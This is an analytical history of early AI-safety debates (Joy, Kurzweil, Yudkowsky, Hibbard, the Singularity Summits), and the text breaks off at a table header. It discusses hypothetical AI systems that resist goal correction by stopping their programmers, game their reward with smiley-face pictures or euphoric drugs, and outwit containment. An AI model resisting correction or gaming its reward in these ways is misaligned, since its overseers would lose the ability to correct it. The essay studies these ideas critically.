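Joy had asked for a larger discussion. He first made his case in October 1999 in a brief talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). In *Wired* he proposed that the academy take up the subject together with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957.

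No government relinquished research on robotics or AI as a result. The nearest thing to what Joy wanted was a set of voluntary guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. The guidelines asked developers not to build machines that could replicate in a natural environment, but did not cover intelligent machines.

Joy wanted less restriction than many readers had supposed. By 2005 he was a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology, among other things. He told Kurzweil in an email that he had never intended to give up whole fields, and that he favoured narrower limits, such as bans on self-replicating nanomachines and on publishing the gene sequences of dangerous germs. Kurzweil mostly agreed, but wanted to exempt defensive nanomachines and probes sent to other solar systems from the ban on replication. Their remaining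 disagreement was mainly about how fine-grained the limits should be.

### What Kurzweil promised in 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that full nanotechnology would arrive around 2025 and that a computer would pass the Turing test, by being taken for a person in conversation, around 2029. He expected the singularity in the mid-2040s, when human intelligence would multiply by billions.

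Kurzweil predicted that machines in the bloodstream would clear out toxins, repair DNA and keep people at a biological age in their thirties. Cheap manufacturing would end hunger and poverty. The most important change, in his view, was the merger of human brains with artificial intelligence, after which people could change their bodies at will or do without them.

Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of such promises. This does not seem to have happened, and the nanotechnology he expected in 2025 has not arrived either.

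Kurzweil accepted the logic of an intelligence explosion but did not think it would begin the moment a machine matched a person. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall would not get very far if asked to improve human intelligence, and that a machine that only equalled them would do no better. A machine equal to a hundred trained engineers, and later to a million, could make those improvements. He therefore expected about fifteen years of rapid but not explosive progress after 2029. His view of safety relied on people being able to accept or reject each new step during that time.

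### A page and a half on danger from AI

Kurzweil called unfriendly AI "an even more compelling existential risk" than self-replicating nanomachines, but he gave it far less space. His chapter on dangers runs from page 391 to page 426. Pages 397 to 400 and 416 to 420, along with several shorter passages, deal mostly with engineered germs and nanomachines. He discusses protection from AI in one paragraph in the middle of the chapter, a short section on page 420 and an item in the closing list of recommendations, about a page and a half in total.

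Kurzweil also discussed nanomachines in much more detail than AI. He calculated that they could convert all the carbon in living things in about 130 rounds of copying, at a hundred seconds each, although they would need weeks to spread around the globe. He made no comparable estimate for AI, and the defences he proposed against it were also less detailed.

| Technology | Danger | Kurzweil's defence | What would end the danger |
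|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | A deadly virus that spreads easily and has a long incubation period | Broad antiviral treatments, worldwide monitoring for new germs, faster regulatory approval | Antiviral nanomachines, in the 2020s |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that replicate without limit | An immune system of defensive nanomachines, and designs that need codes from a secure server to replicate | Artificial intelligence beyond the human level |
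| Artificial intelligence beyond the human level | Machines that do not stay friendly to people | An open market, and a society that fosters liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge | He named nothing |

Kurzweil expected each technology to deal with the danger from the one before it. Nothing comes after superhuman AI to deal with that.

### "Because it will be us"

Critics picked out two claims that Kurzweil makes in the book about controlling AI. On page 420 he writes that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He reasons that AI will come out of many separate projects and that people will build it into their infrastructure, bodies and brains. He also thought that an open market, in which each step has to win acceptance, would spread widely held human values better than secret government programmes. He presented this as the most constructive approach and said there could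 be no absolute protection.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who was also in dispute with Yudkowsky over how to design safe AI, liked the book but thought it failed on this subject. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, replied to the claim about values by asking, "But which of us?" His answer was the wealthy and powerful first, and the rest later if the first group allowed it. Without regulation, he expected differences in intelligence between people to grow larger than the present difference between people and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts. He expected the least intelligent to receive correspondingly little respect.

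Hibbard also pointed out that "we" build and control nuclear weapons, and that Kurzweil could hardly believe an open market would have managed them better. In the same month as the review, Kurzweil and Joy argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil thus supported secrecy for a virus while relying on the market to handle a danger he considered greater.

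Even if everyone gets to merge with AI on equal terms, the claim has a further problem, because a merger would give the new minds human values to begin with but would not guarantee that they kept them. Kurzweil expected the biological part of a person's thinking to stay about the same while the artificial part grew exponentially and soon predominated. Eventually there would be no biological part, and he wrote only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential". Vinge had seen this problem in 1993, when he asked what fellow feeling a mind that had grown for thousands of years could have with the person it used to be. The claim also does not apply to an AI built as a separate machine.

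### "No purely technical strategy"

Kurzweil makes the other claim on page 424, where he says of dangerous AI that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because, he argues, a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. He therefore recommends that people foster good values in their own society, in the hope that AI will adopt them, and admits that this advice is vague.

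His reason is a strong argument against barriers. A nanomachine that needs codes from a secure server to replicate is not clever enough to steal them. An intelligent machine might be, just as Vinge's prisoners would eventually get out of the house.

Hibbard objected that the strategy could be to design the machine so that it does not want to get around the protections. This is a good objection, because Kurzweil assumes without saying so that the machine will try. A parent can easily outwit a two-year-old but does not use this to get away, because the parent doesn't want to. More intelligence would not change that. It might even help, since an AI that wanted to remain safe would resist becoming unsafe, just as the institute's car-painting AI resisted a change of colour. Choosing a machine's goals is a technical strategy, so Kurzweil's conclusion does not follow.

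Kurzweil cited Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI, including the warning that designers would have to "get it right the first time", and called such proposals useful for discussion. But he set them aside because nobody could yet devise a method that would "absolutely ensure" that an AI had human values.

That was true in 2005, and Hibbard's objection does not change it. He showed that escape is not inevitable, but not how to build a machine that will not attempt it. The designers are still less intelligent than the machine, and if they specify the goal badly, it will use its greater ability to pursue the bad goal. Even Wiener's bottle factory, which had almost no intelligence, pursued a badly specified goal.

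Other people might also build machines without such goals. Hibbard proposed using AIs that comply with regulation to detect and eliminate those that do not. This works only if the compliant machines remain at least as capable as the others, but Vinge thought that effective restrictions would make a machine less capable.

But Kurzweil did not require absolute assurance for nanotechnology. He conceded that a determined opponent could defeat every layer of protection against nanomachines, but still wanted society to give defensive technology its highest priority. Hibbard argued that the same logic should apply to AI, where defence would be very difficult but necessary. Kurzweil came close to agreeing when he recommended supporting early work on guiding AI safely, and more of it as superhuman AI approaches. It is hard to see what that work would consist of if no technical strategy could succeed.

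### Kurzweil's position since 2024

Kurzweil has kept both predictions. The publisher's description of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, presents him as the first to predict human-level machines by 2029. According to a Cato Institute review, he now works at Google as a principal researcher and "AI visionary", and still expects people to merge with AI around 2045. In a passage that Human Life Review quotes from the book, he describes adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to the human brain, which would multiply its computing power by millions.

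Kurzweil (2024) also warned, in an essay for *Time* called *The Promise and Peril of AI*, that an AI general enough to thwart an attack could serve an attacker too. His 2005 plan for germs and nanomachines was to keep the defences a step ahead of the weapons, but if one AI system can do both jobs, whoever is ahead in defence is also ahead in attack.

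## Creating Friendly AI, 2001, and its first critics

In April 2001, a year after Joy's essay, Yudkowsky began circulating his treatise *Creating Friendly AI*. Its main proposal was an AI that treats its own goals as possibly mistaken and therefore wants its programmers to correct them. Within two days, *Wired* had covered the treatise and Yudkowsky was in an argument on the extropians' mailing list. Bill Hibbard, who later reviewed Kurzweil's book, was his most persistent critic and argued with him for years about a rival design.

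Yudkowsky had at first wanted the singularity to come soon and expected a superintelligent machine to be good without any help. *Wired* quoted an earlier line of his: "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity."

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky later described these years in a series of essays for the blog Overcoming Bias. The essays are harsh about his younger self, but they rely on memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on the website Read the Sequences, he admits that he can't stand rereading his old writing and isn't sure of the order, or even the year, of some events.

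At nine Yudkowsky read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who expected mass famine or feared nuclear power. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he grew up suspecting that anyone who mentioned the risks of a technology wanted either easy applause or a ban. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion and decided at once to spend his life creating one. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought this was plainly false, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and nobody could explain a puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality", as he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*.

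In 1997 Yudkowsky tried to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than another, so that case can be ignored. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy and need a superintelligence to find it for them. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity was claiming either that extinction was right or that nothing was right or wrong, in which case building it could not be wrong.

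The argument assumes that building the machine has no value if life has no meaning. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *V* be the value of building the machine if it does. The expected value of building it is then *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0, so only *V* matters. Yudkowsky assumed that *V* was positive because he thought a machine that discovered what was right would be bound to do it. He later identified this as the main error. He had treated "right" as if it meant an argument that compels every mind, and no such argument need exist.

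The zero value for a world where life has no meaning is doubtful too, and Yudkowsky's doubts began there. In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life had no meaning. He first thought that ignoring them would not be wrong in a meaningless world. But they would have a reason to support a rival project that respected their wishes, and he hated the idea of a fight over the singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer to live. He therefore began to work out how programmers could give an AI a morality, as a fallback for a case he still thought unlikely.

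In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky argued with other enthusiasts who thought that defence against hostile nanotechnology would be easy. Some proposed walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate he had realised that humanity could become extinct. He then decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to continue with the same plan.

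In 2001, Yudkowsky gave up an earlier idea for an open-source project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would have tried anything that seemed like it might produce a superintelligence. But in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says he still meant to start writing code as soon as the institute had enough money, with friendly AI as a contingency plan.

Yudkowsky gave a more flattering account earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He says there that he made a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen, took until twenty to admit there was a problem, and then immediately asked what would happen if the programmers did not get it right on the first try. The two accounts agree on the dates, and both could be true if he asked this question after starting on the fallback. But they give different impressions of how seriously he took the danger in 2000, and the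 later one, in which friendly AI starts as a patch on a bad argument, is harder to explain as vanity.

### An AI that wants correction

Yudkowsky defined friendliness as whatever behaviour a person would roughly call friendly in a machine that makes plans in the real world, including one that has advanced far beyond people. This definition ruled out any method that relied on keeping the AI stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the AI advanced.

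An AI with a fixed goal resists correction, as the car-painting AI does. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of an AI with three goals whose programmers try to delete the third. Judged by the AI's present goals, a future in which it pursues all three is better than one in which it pursues only two, so the AI stops the programmers.

This problem does not arise with smaller goals that serve a larger one. Someone driving home by the bridge will give up the goal of reaching it on hearing that it is closed, because the route matters only if it leads home. A final goal normally serves nothing further, so there is no similar reason to give it up. The treatise's main idea was to provide such a reason by having the AI treat its highest goals as guesses about what friendliness really is, and regard its programmers as people who know more about that than it does. Yudkowsky called this external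 reference semantics.

The treatise gives no figures for this step, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the AI is 90 percent sure that its third goal is what the designers meant, and believes they would ask to delete a correct goal once in 100 cases and a mistaken goal 90 times in 100. Out of 1,000 such goals, 900 would be correct and lead to 9 requests, while 100 would be mistaken and lead to 90. When a request arrives, the chance that the goal is correct falls from 90 percent to 9 in 99, or about 9 percent. An AI that kept the goal would then probably be pursuing a mistake by its own standard. The AI can work this out before any request arrives, so it has a reason to keep listening to the designers.

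Yudkowsky warned that uncertainty was not enough. If the AI cared only about the signal that changes its goals, the signal would become its real goal, and it would try to produce the signal on its own. To avoid this, the AI would have to value the programmers' words as evidence. A person who wants a warm room does not hold a match under the thermometer, because the reading would no longer reflect the room's temperature.

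A comic scene in the treatise shows four versions of this design. In each, a programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI proposes to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first version has a fixed goal and ignores all protests. The second also has the goal of satisfying the programmer, so it offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The third understands that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane programmer wants and gladly accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the American Midwest during the conversation. The fourth asks first, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does much less harm than accidentally destroying the Midwest.

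In the third version, the programmer objects at once but is still too late, so an AI's willingness to accept correction is not enough when the AI is fast. Wiener's factory owner, by contrast, could have stopped the machine at any time in six months but lacked the information.

Yudkowsky wanted the design to correct badly chosen goals and also to survive mistakes in the programmers' underlying philosophy, so that any competent team would end up with the same friendly AI if they gave it enough correct material at the start. This makes the invented figures above less reassuring, because they depend on the AI believing that its programmers object mostly when something is wrong. If it came to think that they were as likely to object to a correct goal as to a mistaken one, a request would leave the probability at 90 percent, and the AI would have no reason to obey. An AI meant to outgrow its programmers'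 philosophy may well reach that opinion, and the outcome would then depend on whether the opinion was correct.

The treatise also proposed a flight recorder that would store everything an AI received from outside, so that people could replay its history and look for tampering. A complete check would take as much computing power as the AI had used since it was first turned on. Yudkowsky expected only very well funded projects to be able to afford this and did not think the institute would be among them at the start. As a less demanding substitute, he suggested frequent backups and an AI that would help its programmers build a readable, tamper-proof log of its thoughts. This substitute works only if the AI is still friendly when it helps build the log.

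### The reception in April 2001

Friendly AI was already being discussed on the extropians' mailing list in September 2000, when Dan Fabulich (2000) quoted and answered a message in which Yudkowsky raised a difficulty with his own idea. Yudkowsky argued that the best way to play chess is the same whether the player's final goal is friendly or hostile, so an AI that learns mostly from such tasks will become sophisticated about everything except friendliness, which will remain simple and brittle.

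Yudkowsky took time off from another paper to write what he thought would be a short piece on Friendly AI. It took eight months and came to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the paper it was meant to be part of. Yudkowsky (2001) announced it on the list on 18 April and told readers that it contained the answer to their question, whatever the question was.

The next day, *Wired* published Declan McCullagh's story "Making HAL Your Pal". The story passes the first of the four tests, since a national publication had reported on friendly AI and its reporter had asked AI researchers for their opinions. One, whom McCullagh did not name, replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." This does not address any step of the argument, because an AI that resists correction would be dangerous whether or not the person who pointed this out had written a program.

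Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gave a short argument for not being worried. He said the obstacles to building a reasonably intelligent system were so enormous that the problem of making it friendly would be "relatively easy to solve" by comparison. But that problem could be easier than building AI and still be too hard for the people who try to solve it. He also assumed that somebody would solve it in time.

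Halevy's view was closer to the Singularity Institute's than the story suggested. In its introductory article of 2001, the institute also expected making an AI friendly to take little effort compared with building one. They disagreed about whether the work needed to start early. Halevy had no reason to hurry if intelligent machines were very far off, while the institute thought true AI might arrive within ten years.

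The institute printed praise from two well-known futurists at the front of the treatise. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Drexler wrote that it had begun to fill one of the largest remaining gaps in the picture of humanity's future. The publisher chose these endorsements, and neither shows which parts of the argument its writer accepted. Goertzel later rejected the institute's central thesis.

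Some of the extropians, who should have been the friendliest audience, sided with the unnamed researcher. Eugene Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was certainly real but his project was not, and that nothing convinces people better than a killer demo. Adrian Tymes (2001) agreed. He complained that he had offered months earlier to help build part of the system, and that Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until the notes were ready. Tymes had seen no notes since and suspected that they might not exist. He urged Yudkowsky to publish whatever he had, arguing that complex systems never get finished when one person tries to build them alone.

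Tymes did not doubt the danger, though. He thought there was a small chance, a few percent at most, that Yudkowsky's handling of the sudden publicity would determine whether the singularity came with friendly AI by 2010 or with unfriendly AI after 2030. Yudkowsky (2001) answered that the work could not start until the institute had at least one full-time person to run it. Five days later another sceptic, Matthew Gingell, told him to unsubscribe and accomplish something, or get used to answering questions about his vision. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he was happy to answer questions about friendly AI, which he had now written up. Both critics questioned whether Yudkowsky could build anything and hardly discussed his argument about goals.

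Yudkowsky complained that the *Wired* story told readers about him and not about the idea. In an email to McCullagh, Yudkowsky (2001) praised the headline and the summary but objected to the first sentence, which began with his name and his "young life". He had not attended high school or college, so he depended on people judging his work, and the article gave them nothing to judge. He would have liked it to mention uncertain goals, or even to explain in one sentence that the AI itself wants to be friendly. He did not mind the hostile quotation, writing that a distinguished scientist's scorn neither proves nor disproves a theory that anyone would expect to be controversial.

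He was right about the effect on readers. A cognitive scientist could have formed a view of the fixed-goal problem from a paragraph like the one about the three goals, but could only form an impression of a confident young man without a degree. He was more exasperated by the demand for code. The institute admitted everywhere that it had no code, he wrote, and was begging for money to start writing some.

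### Stopping, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to start. He says the change came from trying to write a science-fiction story about a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. He already had two examples of processes that steer the future, human intelligence and natural selection, and this third one made him see what they had in common. Such a process pushes the world towards whatever outcome is built into it, and nothing in the process makes that outcome good.

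He then reexamined the goal system he had designed in 1997. As far as the design made sense, he now thought it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone in the process. In 2001 he had recommended friendly AI as a precaution. He had not been sure that a superintelligence could fill the universe with something worthless, although the AI in his comic scene proposes to fill it with copies of its programmer.

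In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes deciding that he had to stop and admit he was not ready. He says this hurt his standing with other people working on AGI, who gave credit to those who had code and some credit to those who needed only funding to begin. They had no category for someone who intended to build an AGI but was still trying to find out how. The unnamed researcher and the extropians had all asked for running code, which would have been dangerous to give them if Yudkowsky's later view is right.

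This is the clearest change of practice to come out of the early debate, and the person who changed had raised the concern himself. Yudkowsky also reports that he more or less persuaded one AGI developer to take friendliness into account. That developer had planned to rely on evolutionary algorithms (programs that improve by random variation and selection). Others told him that the problem was too hard, or that a project that delayed for safety would lose to one that did not. The second reply is a serious argument, similar to Vinge's point about unrestricted rivals. Yudkowsky answered that being ahead of other projects would not save anyone whose own machine was unsafe.

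*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was Yudkowsky's next attempt to say what a friendly AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

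Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should predict what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 percent. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would have to shut down safely.

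The result was meant to be only a starting point, since the people consulted might prefer a different arrangement altogether. Yudkowsky thought this gave his proposal an advantage over any list of moral rules. He argued that people who wanted to program four great principles into an AI never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong four. Under his proposal, if the AI predicted that people would come to regret a rule, it would change the rule beforehand.

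Yudkowsky presented the paper as provisional, noting that it had gone out of date in two days and that he might scrap the idea in 2005. Under its proposal, programmers would no longer have to know what is good for people, but they would have to specify how to predict the wishes of people wiser than any who exist, which Yudkowsky left as "something complicated". He also did not think this was the most urgent problem. He now wrote that keeping a well-specified goal stable while an AI rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing a framework for goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity. Until somebody had designed one, he considered it premature to argue about what a friendly AI should want.

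Yudkowsky later said that he had not got the theory right in his 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, "not even close", though he could see the beginnings of his new theory in it. He kept the idea that an AI should allow for its makers' mistakes. He no longer thought that friendliness was the easier part of the job, so by 2004 he disagreed with Halevy far more than he had when Halevy spoke to *Wired*. In 2006 he asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to a newer introduction.

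### Hibbard's loving machines

Hibbard published his rival proposal in the same year as the treatise, in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. Kurzweil's keynote speech at a graphics conference in 2000 had been so popular that the organisers invited him back the next day. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) addressed the same subject for the same audience. Hibbard thought Kurzweil was too optimistic in expecting intelligent machines in about thirty years, but he expected them within about a century.

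Hibbard shared many of the hopes. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would know everyone personally, introduce people to their ideal partners, solve social problems better than an army of social workers and free everybody from the need to work. He imagined human minds moving into machines and unlearning their selfishness there. But he thought this future required designing machines that "must love all humans".

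Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous, and he did not want a superintelligent machine looking for loopholes in them. He proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and repeats whatever earns it a reward. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more powerful machines as the source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would have no values that served their own interests.

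Hibbard saw some of the pitfalls. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, since that would raise the average. He wanted it to regard people as a mother regards her children, valuing each one and giving most attention where it is needed. A machine rewarded just for being with people might force its company on them, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it.

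Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about this on SL4, a mailing list for discussing the singularity. In December 2002 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a design had to remain stable even when the AI could modify itself completely. He also thought Hibbard was asking for too little, because he was defending against fears of AI and not asking how far morality could go once minds were free of their evolutionary past. Hibbard replied that rewards work in both directions and that his book described a kind of heaven on earth. At this stage each was defending his design's larger promise as well as its safety.

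Yudkowsky's main objection was that Hibbard's machine would learn the wrong thing. In May 2003 he wrote on the list that it could meet its goal with a drug that produced constant euphoria, or with enormous numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The design would seem to work while the machine was too weak to replace people. Three years later, in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom, he quoted Hibbard's article and asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

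Hibbard (2006) sent a reply to several mailing lists on 5 June. Yudkowsky's chapter had immediately followed Hibbard's proposal with a story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect tanks in photographs but had learned to detect cloudy days. Hibbard pointed out that he had never proposed that kind of network. He argued that anybody able to build a superintelligence could also build a machine that recognised human expressions better than any person and would not be fooled by a picture of a smiley face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he objected more sharply that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

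The machine might, without contradiction, know which faces are human and still get its reward from the pictures. In the 2001 design, engineers train the recogniser first and then fix it in place, so whatever the machine learns afterwards improves its plans but not its reward. Similarly, many people know that a sweetener contains no sugar and enjoy it anyway. Yudkowsky made a similar argument at the time, replying that a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about tanks if it had learned from the same photographs.

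A very accurate recogniser is a better defence, but accuracy in ordinary use may not be enough, because a powerful machine would search for whatever scored highest. If a recogniser is wrong about one object in a billion, a person who meets objects by chance will probably never notice. But a machine that can manufacture any object can look for one that the recogniser gets wrong and make nothing else. Even a perfect recogniser of happiness would not rule out the euphoric drug, since people who took it might really be happy.

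Hibbard's last complaint was fair, because Yudkowsky was still attacking the fixed recogniser that Hibbard had replaced in a 2004 paper. In the newer design, one set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's model of who is human and who is happy, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised as human. A second set would learn how to act. Two days after his first message, Hibbard wrote that he repudiated the fixed version and asked Yudkowsky to quote something else. Yudkowsky nevertheless opened *Magical Categories* (2008) with the passage from 2001, remarking that it was no straw man because a peer-reviewed journal had published it.

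The newer design had more in common with *Creating Friendly AI* than either man acknowledged. In both, people were meant to be able to correct the machine's idea of what is good, but it was hard to ensure that the corrections really came from people. Yudkowsky objected that tiny speakers chirping their approval might satisfy Hibbard's machine, and he had himself warned in 2001 that an AI could mistake the signal for the thing it was supposed to indicate. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would know the difference, but this again doesn't explain why it would care.

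In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that people quickly reject the smiley face because they apply their own complicated values without noticing that the machine lacks them. This explains well why the problem is easy to overlook, but it does not show that a machine could never learn those values from enough examples and corrections, as Hibbard by then hoped it would.

### Hibbard on politics

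In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), Hibbard also accused the institute of ignoring politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had rejected both regulation and relinquishment. Yudkowsky had written that if Congress ever regulated AI, the rules would probably be "completely unworkable". He relied instead on the likelihood that the most advanced projects would employ the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make an AI friendly.

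Hibbard thought this misjudged who would make the decisions. The most powerful AIs, he argued, would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on researchers' $5,000 computers. These owners would choose values that served profit or military power, whatever the researchers they employed might prefer. Only a public movement that pushed governments to regulate AI could make the owners protect everyone else. Hibbard wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, which he compared to the rules on cars and household chemicals that people accept because they make the products better.

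He was right about the computers, since the leading AI systems now run in data centres that cost billions of dollars and belong to large companies. His point also exposes a gap in the treatise. An AI that faithfully corrects itself towards its programmers' intentions is only as good as those intentions, and the programmers may be following an employer's orders. Hibbard complained that the institute's guidelines did not strictly define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organisation could interpret them to suit itself. He added that the treatise defined friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out, because it required separating what all human minds share from what is peculiar to individuals. Until a superintelligence could do this, the programmers were free to choose the values that would guide the AI.

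Hibbard's own proposal had a similar weakness. A law requiring machines to love people would need a definition of love or happiness that an inspector could check, and the two men could not agree on one. When the institute asked for an enforceable regulation, Hibbard supplied a draft. But in 2003 nobody knew how to build a machine that reliably valued human happiness, so developers would not have known how to comply.

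Hibbard also thought the institute had contempt for the general public and compared its members with the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he still called for "a broad political movement", and he now presented regulation as a way to protect social equality.

Yudkowsky did not come to support regulation in these years. In his email about the *Wired* story, he had predicted that the government might well interfere and spoil the singularity, and in his later essays he still thought his old doubts about governments were largely correct. But he wrote that his earlier hopes for science and private industry now seemed to him equally wrongheaded.

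## The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Summits were public conferences where advocates of friendly AI shared a stage with Kurzweil, longevity researchers, roboticists and investors. The first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The summits continued every year until 2012, when the Singularity Institute sold the event to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Reporters who attended heard the warnings and the hopes in the same weekend, so their articles are good evidence of which made the stronger impression.

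According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the institute founded the conference with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a supporter of the institute. But Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute at the time, said that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program organised the first meeting and that the institute co-sponsored it with Kurzweil's website and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. The meetings stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008, then alternated between there and New York. About 600 people came in 2007, and estimates for 2009 range from just over 800 to about 900.

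The 2006 speakers included Bostrom on existential risks, Kurzweil on whether the takeoff would be hard or soft, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed much of what the others hoped for. Later programmes included people with no stake in the singularity, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the magician and debunker James Randi. Some of the invitations had lasting effects. The philosopher David Chalmers began a long paper on the singularity after being invited to the 2009 Summit, as Chalmers (2010) acknowledges. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, which Thiel later funded.

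### "Horribly afraid"

A month before the first Summit, Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer healthy lives, recommended the event to readers. Its post, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, quoted an announcement that called the singularity "neither utopian or dystopian". A reader named Kip Werking commented that the singularity would almost certainly be one or the other, and that the institute's members seemed far too confident of utopia.

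Michael Anissimov, later the institute's media director, was baffled. "Everyone is horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster," he replied, adding that he and his colleagues spent much of their time arguing that it was more likely to go wrong than right.

Werking asked why people who dreaded the singularity worked so hard to bring it about. He knew the usual answer, that a group concerned with friendliness should reach it before one that is not, but he thought it unclear whether hurrying or waiting gave better odds. Emerson called this a complete misunderstanding. He wrote that the institute wanted to find out whether friendly AI was feasible and would build it only if the research showed that it was.

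Werking then quoted the institute's website. According to one page, the institute existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". The same page mentioned protecting the integrity of the singularity, but none of the passages he quoted made the plan depend on the outcome of any research. Emerson accepted that the text gave the wrong impression and said that some of it was four or five years out of date.

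That would date the text to 2001 or 2002, when Yudkowsky still wanted to start writing code as soon as the money arrived. Anissimov was probably right about what the members felt in 2006, but Werking was right about what a visitor would read, because the institute had changed its mind on its most important question and left the old answer on its website. Emerson hoped to update the site after the Summit, but only if that turned out to be the best use of the staff's time.

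Werking's last question was harder. If the singularity was likely to be dreadful, he asked, why not try to delay it, even for a day? Emerson had already said that somebody would probably build a self-improving AI sooner or later. That is a reason to prepare, but also to want more time, especially given Emerson's complaint that almost no qualified people were studying the problem. Emerson thanked Werking for the discussion and did not pursue the question further.

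### Hibbard's letter

Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky's old opponent, complained instead that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He had checked the speakers' statements on the Summit's website, and he raised the objection three days before the meeting in an open letter, *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006).

In Hibbard's account, nobody argued for a position between prohibiting AI and leaving it to its developers. Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology but, as far as Hibbard knew, not AI. Kurzweil seemed pessimistic about regulating AI. Yudkowsky was clear about the danger but openly contemptuous of regulation, and Hibbard believed that Yudkowsky's institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments had time to react. McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies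 altogether, which Hibbard thought shameful, given how much good they could do, and politically impossible.

Hibbard was puzzled that the organisers had not invited James Hughes, a transhumanist who favoured regulation, and suggested the Dalai Lama as another interesting speaker. One reader advised him to submit questions to the Summit instead, and he sent two messages. Hughes spoke the following year and suggested that if AI proved dangerous enough, perhaps only governments should own it, as with nuclear weapons.

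### Counting the talks

The programmes of 2007 and 2009 allow a rough estimate of how much time the Summits gave to danger. The estimate counts talks by single speakers and excludes introductions, panels and staged conversations. The talks fall into three groups. The first contains talks mainly about how new technology might harm people or how to keep it safe. The second contains talks about its benefits, longer life, improved or uploaded minds, and forecasts of technological progress. The third contains talks on neuroscience, methods of building AI and other subjects, along with talks whose titles are too vague to classify. The grouping is based mostly on titles, and in some cases on reporters' descriptions. The 2007 titles come from MIRI's list of recordings, which may omit some talks, and the 2009 titles come from the full programme in a compilation by Andy Ross.

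| Summit | Talks counted | Risk or friendliness | Benefits, longevity and forecasts | Other |
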